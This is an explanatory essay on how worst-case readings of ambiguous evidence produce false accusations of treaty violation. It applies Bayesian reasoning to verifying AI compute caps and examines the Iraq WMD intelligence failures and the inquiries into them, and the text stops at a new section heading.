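# How worst-case readings of ambiguous evidence lead to false accusations of treaty violation

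## What counts as a worst-case reading of evidence about a treaty?

In arms control, a government makes a worst-case reading when it treats evidence that fits both an innocent and a guilty explanation as if it showed guilt. States that limit their weapons by agreement watch one another for cheating, mostly from a distance, with satellites, seismometers and intercepted communications, and sometimes with inspectors on the ground. Much of what they see has more than one explanation. A government that assumes guilt too readily may make a false accusation, which is a charge of violation against a state that is complying, but it may overlook real cheating if it leans too far the other way. Governments made both mistakes during and after the Cold War. They could make them again under an agreement to limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI), because the same chips and buildings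 can be used for both permitted and forbidden work.

Suppose two states have agreed to declare all their large AI computing sites, and an undeclared building draws ten megawatts of electricity around the clock, about as much as eight or nine thousand American homes. An analyst who reports a violation from the electricity use alone has made a worst-case reading. The building may hold a secret AI project, but it may instead hold a bank's servers, or a cryptocurrency mine whose owner never thought the declaration rules applied. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, equates a load of that size with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. It also cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed ten megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About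 AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) noted that over 80 per cent of data-centre power at the time went to work other than AI.

Seismologists in the early 1960s also could not always tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. Inspectors could have checked on site, but an inspection is also a chance to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how Nikita Khrushchev proposed three visits a year while Washington asked for seven, and the test ban they signed in 1963 left out underground tests. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, complained of Cold War enforcers who took earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites, and who presented "worst-case analysis as if it were proven fact". The fault lies in treating the worst case as proven, since a defence ministry can plan for it without believing it.

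### Monitoring, assessment and the compliance judgement

Monitoring means collecting data relevant to an obligation, for example that a building draws ten megawatts, has large chillers beside it and appears in no declaration. Assessment means deciding what those data show, for example that the building probably does, or probably does not, house AI chips doing forbidden work. A compliance judgement is a finding that a state has or has not broken a particular obligation, and it requires the text of the agreement as well as the facts. People often use "verification" for the whole process, though Ifft reserves the word for the judgement, which political leaders make. American practice puts some of these steps in separate documents. When a president submits a treaty to the Senate, the Secretary of State signs a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence agencies are likely to supply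 a separate one on monitoring (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

Assessing what a state is doing and judging whether it has violated a treaty can lead to opposite conclusions. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, so that neither side could use them to run a nationwide missile defence. According to Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, the radar clearly belonged to the early-warning network and was unsuitable for directing a missile defence. Its location still violated the treaty, as the Soviet Union eventually admitted. The reverse can happen under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions but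 not preparations for them, a point the negotiators discussed explicitly. An analyst could be right that a state is preparing a site for a nuclear test even though the state has not violated the treaty.

Loose vocabulary makes it easy to slide from one step to the next. Ifft singles out the word "capability". Reporting that a country has the capability to make biological weapons sounds like an accusation, but any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has that capability. Sometimes the facts are clear, but how the treaty's rule applies to them is not. DeSutter (2009), who ran the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, described a dispute over SS-23 missiles. American officials could examine the hardware closely, including a connecting section that would let each missile carry a nuclear warhead, but they still had to work out who "possessed" the missiles in the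 treaty's sense.

Different agreements leave the judgement to different bodies. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow provided no neutral body to decide. Each side judged the data for itself and took any complaint to a joint commission that met in secret. Inspection teams could record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because a ruling may need information from sources that the team never sees. The State Department's annual compliance report to Congress does sometimes charge a "violation". International bodies, such as the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, generally confine themselves to "noncompliance", and many smaller states depend on them because they cannot evaluate the technical evidence themselves. Acton (2014) observed in *International Verification and Intelligence* that national intelligence agencies and international organisations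 both try to assess compliance with the same kinds of treaty. A statement that a state "was found in violation" can therefore rest on the opinion of its chief rival or on the vote of a large board, and the two deserve different weight. Podvig and Woolf add that compliance assessments are nearly always a matter of judgement, and that politics sometimes decides them.

Some binding obligations come from UN Security Council resolutions rather than treaties. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and it created two successive inspection bodies, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, to see that Iraq did so. When American and British intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq still had such weapons, the obligations at issue came chiefly from these resolutions. The problems of evidence are the same as under a treaty, but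 the politics differ because the Council both sets the obligation and has the authority to act on a breach.

The seriousness of a breach also matters. Ifft distinguishes late or incorrect paperwork, minor breaches that become politically important, and violations that matter militarily. If the ten-megawatt building should have been on the list and was not, its government has broken the declaration rule, but this may be only a paperwork failure. A charge that the government is secretly training a forbidden AI model could still be false.

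### False accusations and missed violations

An observer who must either charge a state or clear it can go wrong in two ways.

| | The state is complying | The state is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer charges a violation** | False accusation | Correct charge |
| **Observer charges none** | Correct clearance | Missed violation |

Suppose an agency scores every undeclared building on how suspicious it looks and charges a violation whenever the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hidden sites but also accuses more innocent owners, and raising it does the reverse. The agency could avoid this tradeoff only if every guilty building scored higher than every innocent one, in which case the evidence would not be ambiguous. To reduce one error without increasing the other, the agency needs better evidence, such as an inspection inside the building. A method that flags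 every building would catch every violation but be useless, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) evaluates each monitoring method both on its chance of detecting a violation quickly and on how often it raises false alarms.

Technical work can measure these error rates, at least roughly, but it cannot settle how much uncertainty to accept. The 1963 figures of three and seven inspections were both political judgements on that question. Daley describes how the argument continued over "cavity decoupling", a real technique for muffling an underground test by setting it off inside a large cavern. Opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason enough to reject it. Supporters stressed how hard the technique would be to carry out and how much a state would lose if caught.

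An observer can also decline to give a verdict, and often should. Nobody can prove that a state has no forbidden activity anywhere, because the inspectors may have visited the wrong site or come on the wrong day. Ifft accepts this principle but warns that, taken far enough, it would keep every compliance dispute open for ever. Writing after the invasion of Iraq, he thought governments had by then gone from seeing nonexistent violations to avoiding real ones.

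### How much a sign should change a belief

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. In its odds form, the odds of guilt before the evidence (the prior odds), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, give the odds of guilt afterwards (the posterior odds):

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{guilty})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{innocent})}=\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{innocent}\mid\text{evidence})}$$

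The likelihood ratio, the middle term, measures how much more probable the evidence is if the state is cheating than if it is not. The prior odds should start from the base rate, which is how common violations are in similar cases.

Some invented numbers illustrate the rule. If one in every 100 undeclared buildings of this size hides a forbidden AI project, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The analyst now learns that the building draws power around the clock, as data centres of every sort do. If 95 per cent of buildings with a hidden project show constant load and 95 per cent of the others do too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99. Constant load is what the analyst would expect from a hidden project, but it should not change the estimate. The analyst then learns that the building is receiving liquid-cooling equipment, which the newest AI chips often need. If 60 per cent of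 buildings with a hidden project would receive such deliveries, against 6 per cent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the odds rise to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. This is a real reason to look harder at the building, though it is still about ten times more likely to be innocent than to hide a project.

A worst-case reading assigns evidence a likelihood ratio far above the true one. Analysts usually make this error by asking only whether a cheating state would produce the evidence, and not how often an honest state would produce it too. Adding more signs that are equally likely in both cases does not strengthen the accusation, because ten ratios of 1 multiply to 1. Even when signs are informative, their ratios can be safely multiplied only if the signs are independent of each other. Cooling equipment and the extra water pipes that serve it are almost one sign, so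 an analyst who counts them as two will overstate the case.

An analyst can be highly suspicious without making a worst-case reading. One who has good grounds to put the prior odds of a violation at 9 to 1, perhaps because the state has cheated in this way before, will still put them at 9 to 1 after seeing the electricity figures, and may well be right. But citing those figures as confirmation would be a mistake.

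### Compute, compute caps and breakout time

Developers train an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. "Compute" is the processing power needed, counted in operations or in chips. Developers use AI chips, which carry out many calculations in parallel, and connect thousands of them in data centres, which supply the heavy power and cooling the chips need. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that compute appeals to people who want to verify limits on AI because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, count and withhold, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC manufacturing about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

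*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Finishing it in about two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s running continuously and 32 megawatts of power.

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation used to train a model, or on the chips an actor may use without monitoring. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how many chips each party owns is comparatively simple to verify, because inspectors need only establish that there are no large undeclared clusters and can ignore what the declared ones are doing. A limit on training runs is harder to verify because inspectors need some knowledge of what the machines are doing, and one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare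 would prohibit training runs above a stated size. One sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, another at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>, so the strictest limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest.

No international compute cap is in force as of early December 2026, but the United States and China have agreed to a formal dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's September report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents, though President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI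 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Breakout time, a term from nuclear policy, is how long a state would need to reach the forbidden capability after it starts cheating. For a compute cap, it depends heavily on where the limit is set. At the chip speed and utilisation that *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* assumes, 10,000 H100s in the ten-megawatt building would need about four years to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about five months for 10<sup>26</sup>, two weeks for 10<sup>25</sup> and a day and a half for 10<sup>24</sup>. A state would need much longer if it had to build the site first instead of using chips it already runs on permitted work, and others might notice the construction.

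The other party has to detect the cheating, assess what it has seen and respond within the breakout time. If detection takes a month and an effective response takes two, a five-month breakout leaves two months for assessment, but a two-week breakout ends before the cheating is detected. American and Soviet negotiators used a similar standard, which was to detect militarily significant violations early enough to offset them. Paul Nitze, who had advised the Reagan administration on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of this. Podvig and Woolf judge that the nuclear balance was possibly robust enough to withstand some ambiguous or non-compliant activity, which allowed the two sides to argue over a radar for years.

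Advanced AI might leave less time to respond to a violation. A trained model can be copied, so a monitoring system that detects a forbidden run only after the copies exist provides, in Daley's terms, information and no warning. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a reason to expect the time for a response to shrink. It models a pause in which both countries stop advancing their AI but keep adding computing power. In the model, the visible gap between them stays the same, but the time the country behind would need to catch up in secret falls towards zero. This effect depends on the growth in computing power, so freezing the stocks with a cap on ownership would weaken it.

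The less time there is, the more tempting it is to judge on the first evidence that arrives. Early evidence tends to be the least useful for telling a permitted data centre from a forbidden one, because power draw, cooling equipment and building size look much the same for both. An inspection or a check of what the chips have been running would distinguish them, but these take time and usually need the suspected state's cooperation. A short breakout time makes waiting more dangerous and may justify acting at a lower probability of guilt, but it does not change the likelihood ratio of evidence such as a steady ten-megawatt load.

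## How did intelligence agencies get Iraq's weapons wrong?

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It was the first Estimate devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. The agencies produced it in about three weeks, instead of the usual several months, while Congress was debating military action. After the invasion of March 2003 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of investigators, spent more than a year in Iraq checking the agencies' conclusions.

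| Subject | What the agencies judged in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and could have a bomb within the decade (moderate confidence) | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories to make more (high confidence) | No stockpiles and no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had restarted production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of agent (high confidence in the weapons) | No credible sign of production after 1991, and only some old munitions |
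| Drones | Iraq was developing small drones, probably to spread biological agents | Drones for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missile ranges | Iraq was deploying missiles that flew beyond the UN limit of 150 kilometres | Correct |
| Scud missiles | Iraq had secretly kept up to a few dozen | None after 1991 |

President Bush appointed the WMD Commission to explain the failure. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) says the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. *Case Study*, the commission's chapter on Iraq, suggests that missile ranges were the exception because analysts could learn a good deal about missiles by technical means from outside the country. They could not learn what Saddam Hussein meant to do with a drone that way. The commission also excused the mistake about Scuds, because the agencies had been open about inferring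 the missiles' existence from gaps in Iraq's accounts.

The survey group's findings have limits. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, told the Senate that he could not rule out a slim chance that some stocks remained, RFE/RL reported. Many of the Iraqi officials the group questioned feared prosecution and had reason to play down their part. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the group's summary of Saddam's aims, concludes that he wanted to recreate Iraq's weapons capability once sanctions ended, though he had no written plan.

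The drone judgement rested on very little evidence. An Iraqi purchasing agent abroad had ordered autopilots, gyroscopes and mapping software that covered the fifty American states. Analysts reasoned that such maps would be useless anywhere else, so the order "strongly" suggested an interest in attacking the United States. The agent said that he had not understood the package and had been afraid of leaving out a part. A CIA analyst checked the seller's website, did not find the software offered beside the autopilots, and concluded that he was lying. The analyst later found that an earlier version of the page had offered it as the agent had described. Several colleagues asked for softer wording, but their request reached George Tenet, the CIA's director, only after the board approving the Estimate had finished, and "strongly" stayed in. President Bush repeated the concern in a speech on 7 October.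 By March 2003 the CIA was telling policymakers that the purchase might have been a mistake.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on some aluminium tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment intercepted overseas. Iraq wanted more than 100,000 of them, according to Albright (2003). The CIA thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were casings for artillery rockets.

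The rocket explanation was easy to check. In 1996 Iraq had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency that it used this alloy in an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81. The new tubes had exactly the same dimensions as that rocket's tubes, including wall thickness, and the Energy Department had circulated those dimensions in August 2001. Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries also made rockets from the alloy.

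Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's recognised authority on conventional weapons, said the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. The CIA took this as support for its own view. The center's two main rocket analysts later told the commission that they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81, Iraq's copy of the Italian Medusa rocket. When a CIA officer proposed getting the Medusa's specifications, the agency refused, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

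Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the tubes for the CIA and found that they could enrich uranium in a centrifuge, but poorly. A centrifuge that Iraq had built before the Gulf War, with German help and carbon-fibre rotors, had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines made from the tubes to produce one bomb a year. It was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

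The CIA answered that Iraq would build whatever centrifuge it could, and that the tubes resembled the aluminium rotors in two old designs. The Energy Department replied that one of these designs, the Beams centrifuge, had never worked beyond a pilot plant. In January 2003, a contractor's spin tests at first seemed to show that the tubes were too weak for a centrifuge. A correction to the results then seemed to show that they were strong enough, but the Energy Department did not accept it.

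Every agency did agree that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this consensus to senior officials. But a tube can be usable in a centrifuge even if it is much better suited to rockets. Ifft warned about this kind of move from capability to accusation.

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency also thought the tubes' manufacturing tolerances were too strict for rockets, although they were looser than those Iraq had previously used for centrifuges. Inexperienced engineers often specify needlessly tight tolerances when they copy a design. The agencies cited the "high" price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of the project's importance, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube, even without the strict tolerances.

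The declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) include the dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes, and added that Iraq had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. The bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive rebuilding of its nuclear programme.

The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that it had sought uranium in Africa. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency told the commission that they would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The phrase "most agencies" in the Estimate therefore hid a disagreement about the central piece of evidence.

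The reports about African uranium came from forged documents describing a sale by Niger. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency spotted the forgery as soon as it saw the papers. The CIA had access to them from October 2002 but did not examine them properly for months.

After the war, the survey group concluded that the tubes were for rockets, though some facts did not fit this conclusion well. Iraqi engineers had been accepting lower-quality local tubes while still trying to import better ones. The investigators attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and to fear of a demanding minister, which led engineers to tighten specifications without working out whether it would help.

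### Why Iraq's denial proved nothing

Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets. The Army's centre called this "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the agencies' disagreement. Iraq did have a long record of trying to hide its activities from foreign intelligence agencies and mislead them. But a government would deny having a secret centrifuge programme whether or not it had one.

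Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the tubes are for centrifuges. Suppose also that Iraq would call them rocket parts 95 per cent of the time if it were hiding centrifuges, and 99 per cent of the time if it were making rockets. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones give much the same answer. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{Iraq says rockets}\mid\text{centrifuges})}{P(\text{Iraq says rockets}\mid\text{rockets})}=\frac{0.95}{0.99}\approx 0.96$$

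Iraq's denial lowers the odds of centrifuges very slightly, from 3 to 1 to about 2.9 to 1, or from a probability of 75 per cent to 74 per cent. This change is too small to clear Iraq, but the denial does not count against Iraq either. An analyst who treats the denial as confirmation makes a logical error, because a confession would have raised the probability of centrifuges, and a denial cannot raise it too.

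Iraq's account could be checked, however. Suppose that tubes bought for the Nasser 81 would match its declared dimensions 95 per cent of the time, and that tubes bought for centrifuges would match them 10 per cent of the time, mostly because Iraq had chosen the size as camouflage. A match then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 and lowers the probability of centrifuges from 75 to 24 per cent. An analyst who believed that a secret programme would use this camouflage half the time would still come down to 61 per cent. The head of Iraq's old enrichment programme later said the disguise would have been of little use, since Iraq had difficulty importing any goods at all.

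### Curveball and the tanker trucks

Before 2000, the agencies thought Iraq could have biological weapons. By October 2002 they were saying that it had them, mainly because of one source, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who claimed to have worked on germ factories mounted on trucks. German intelligence questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. It passed his statements to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001.

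Nobody properly checked who he was. The Pentagon service regarded itself as a "conduit" and left the analysts to assess his credibility. They could judge only whether his account was detailed and technically plausible, which it was. The commission notes that the Estimate called him "credible" in this narrow sense, though an ordinary reader would take the word to mean that he was reliable.

The Estimate attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources. These were Curveball and three others, who had supplied one report each. The Pentagon service had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts began using it again two months later. Another took back his story in October 2003. Policymakers also saw the claims repeatedly in their daily briefings, and the commission thought this "drumbeat" made the claims seem confirmed even when every item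 came from the same person. Allied services that exchanged reports without naming their sources could mislead each other in the same way.

Bayes' rule shows how much it matters whether reports come from independent sources. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance that a man in Curveball's position would invent mobile factories if Iraq had none. His testimony then has a likelihood ratio of at most 5, whether he tells the story once or in a hundred reports. Four independent witnesses of the same quality would have a combined ratio of up to 625. Readers of the Estimate thought they had something like four independent witnesses when they had something close to one.

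Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trucks took, but analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them. In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the service handling him privately told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief's colleagues argued the point with the CIA's weapons analysts in December and lost. Senior officials later disagreed about who had told whom, but Secretary of State Colin Powell heard none of these doubts before he used Curveball's claims at the UN Security Council in February 2003. Investigators eventually established that Curveball had lost his job in 1995 and had been outside Iraq when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident there. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

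By then Curveball's story had also affected the judgement about chemical weapons. One senior analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had begun to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports reversed their thinking. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

The other evidence for the chemical judgement was a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. From March 2002, analysts saw more and more of these trucks at ammunition depots. They inferred that the trucks were there for chemical weapons, that so many trucks meant the army already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have resumed production. If each inference had an 80 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before it, all three would be right only about half the time. The trucks may have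 been there for water or firefighting. The increase was also doubtful, because the United States had expanded its satellite coverage of suspect sites in March 2002. Analysts were comparing a period with many photographs to one with few, and some did not know it.

### From a missed violation to a presumption of guilt

Twelve years earlier, the agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they discovered a large programme that had brought Iraq much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but in the mid-1990s Iraq admitted to more than 30,000. Iraq had also concealed these programmes from inspectors, and its later conduct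 towards the inspectors sustained suspicion.

For most of the 1990s the analysts were suspicious but cautious. In 1997 they wrote that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, and that they could not tell whether that period had begun. As late as December 2000 they saw no major steps towards rebuilding the nuclear programme. During 2002, with the tubes as evidence, they began to worry that they might be surprised again, as they had been in 1991.

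Given Saddam's record, the commission thought it reasonable to start from the hypothesis that he had kept some weapons and wanted more. It objected that this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", after which analysts asked for proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. American policy did place that burden on Iraq, but a legal duty to account for weapons does not make their existence more probable. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq's nuclear programme was dormant.

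Even a failure to find anything could count as evidence of guilt. In a memorandum on the mobile factories, the CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". A search is more likely to fail if there is nothing to find, so these failures should have made the CIA at least slightly less confident that the factories existed.

As war approached, analysts also leaned towards assuming the worst because they knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. They did not say so in the Estimate, so its readers could not tell whether a judgement described what was likely or only the worst that could happen.

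The commission's defence of the starting hypothesis is persuasive, but it also implies a limit to what better analysis could have achieved. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew of some of his decisions to destroy weapons and halt work, and the commission doubted that closer study of Iraqi politics would have changed the agencies' conclusions. Careful analysts writing the 2002 Estimate would probably still have concluded that Iraq had some chemical or biological weapons, but with much less confidence, and they would have told readers that the evidence for new production was weak.

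### Did political pressure change the judgements?

The WMD Commission found no case in which political pressure had made analysts change a judgement. The analysts all said so, and the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation agreed, although he thought those working on Iraq had been under more pressure to produce than any others in the agency's history. The commission considered sharp questioning by officials legitimate, even when the officials disliked the answers.

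The commission did record some contrary evidence. An Energy Department analyst conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. A former senior intelligence officer said that the department's position had made sense politically but not substantively. Analysts in the CIA's weapons centre described managers who rewarded agreement with the prevailing view. The commission's mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence, and the commission took no testimony under oath.

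Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, argued in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006) that this kind of inquiry was too crude, because asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them would reveal only the most blatant cases. He argued that analysts knew which conclusions their superiors would welcome, and that repeated requests for material on one side of a question could skew the reporting as a whole. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, argued in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders press intelligence agencies for support after publicly committing to a disputed policy. In his view, honest mistakes explain why the agencies suspected Iraq but not why their doubts faded so quickly in 2002.

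The timing partly supports each side. Curveball's reports began to change the judgement on biological weapons in 2000, under the previous administration, and the CIA adopted its view of the tubes in 2001, before the public campaign for war. Political pressure in 2002 cannot explain those errors. The judgement on chemical weapons fits Rovner's argument better, since the estimated stockpile rose from 10–100 metric tons to 100–500 in the months before the Estimate. Official interest could also distort a judgement without anyone giving an improper order. Closer attention to Iraq produced more satellite photographs of trucks, and analysts mistook this for an increase in the number of trucks.

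Officials also left doubts out of what they told the public. In May 2002 the White House asked for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons. When officials later revised it to match the secret Estimate, they dropped qualifications such as "we assess". In the secret Estimate, the agencies acknowledged having "little specific information" about the chemical stockpile. The public version, as presented in Kerr's *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD*, says that Iraq "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the wording missing from the public version.

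### The British inquiries

Britain's intelligence agencies made similar mistakes, which two official inquiries examined. A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004. It found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had relied on the intelligence more than was justified. It said the dossier should not have included the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes without explaining which weapons this meant. The committee also thought British analysts had overreacted to earlier errors, creating a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become the accepted view.

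Butler's committee found that some of the most alarming reports came from human sources whom the Secret Intelligence Service later doubted or disowned, while two main sources whom the Service still trusted had given less worrying accounts. The committee differed from the Americans on one point. It considered the British statement that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa well founded, because the statement relied on intelligence other than the forged documents. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

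Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but concluded that ministers had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified. It said the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces Britain's joint assessments, should have told Tony Blair that it had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. It also found that neither the committee nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any such weapons or programmes.

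## Why could Iraq not prove that it had no weapons?

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of the chemical and biological weapons it had not declared to UN inspectors, but twelve years later it still could not prove that they were gone. In April 1991 the Security Council had set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687, which required Iraq to disarm completely and verifiably and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Economic sanctions would continue until the Council decided that Iraq had done enough, but the Council, several of whose members had just fought a war against Iraq, was never obliged to decide that.

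### The secret destruction of 1991

The scientists who had run Iraq's weapons programmes wanted to tell the inspectors everything, because they did not think they could hide work that had involved thousands of people. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, overruled them. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist who has studied Iraqi officials' private papers, said in an Oxford lecture that Kamil decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. The plan failed within weeks, when inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying off equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. After some days of denial, Iraq admitted that it had had such a programme.

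Iraq still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. Its officials feared that admitting to these too would bring another attack, so Iraqi units secretly burned, blew up or buried them. They also got rid of most of the records that could have confirmed this, according to a CIA assessment quoted in Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025). When Iraq began to admit in 1992 what it had done, inspectors were trying to account for every warhead, but nobody could establish how much Iraq had destroyed.

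Some of the surviving records that would have disproved one charge against Iraq were also evidence for another. Papers on the destruction of Scud missile propellant would have helped to show that Iraq could no longer fly the missiles, but officials hid the papers because they also showed that Iraq had made its own oxidiser for the propellant. Iraq refused to mention the security services in its declarations, although they had carried out much of the destruction. Iraq had also tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and senior officials spoke among themselves of the Nuremberg trials.

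After his capture, Saddam told American interrogators that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When they asked whether failing to disclose everything had also been a mistake, he called that a very good question but did not answer.

### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) calls the position Iraq was now in the "cheater's dilemma". New admissions made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place.

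In early 1995 the inspectors confronted Iraq with strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it and end the matter. Kamil objected that Iraq had hidden the biological weapons in its declarations about chemical ones, so a confession would reopen every file. They settled on a compromise that was hard to believe, and in July Iraq admitted making large quantities of biological agents but denied ever putting them into weapons.

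Kamil fled to Jordan on 7 August. Officials did not know what he would reveal, so they packed documents, microfiches and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his farm, and hinted that inspectors should look there. Iraq also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that it had begun a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb after invading Kuwait in 1990. Sceptics on the Security Council said at the time that Iraq was always hiding something. The CIA later concluded that Iraq had made a genuine attempt to disclose its weapons programmes while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995.

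The CIA examined its own part in this in a secret review of January 2006, *Misreading Intentions*, which it declassified six years later. In passages published by Time, the review describes Iraq's moves towards openness as "clumsy but genuine" and says they seemed to confirm that Iraq could conceal forbidden programmes. It also says that analysts give great weight to a party's record of effective deception. Another passage, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*, says that analysts concentrated on the hunt for weapons and thought less about "what would be most important for a paranoid dictatorship to protect".

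The sceptics were partly right, because the 1995 disclosures proved that Iraq had lied for four years and that inspectors with very wide powers had missed important parts of its programmes. But the disclosures were much weaker evidence that Iraq was still hiding something, because a government would have handed over boxes of documents after Kamil's defection whether it had decided to confess everything or meant to keep a few secrets.

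Even a trivial admission was risky for Iraq. Gudrun Harrer, who wrote a history of the nuclear inspections, gives the example of a filament-winding machine, which can make centrifuge rotors. If Iraq had declared the machine after the inspectors seemed to have forgotten it, she explains, they would have asked what else Iraq had left out (reproduced in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, 2020).

### The declaration of December 2002 and the last inspections

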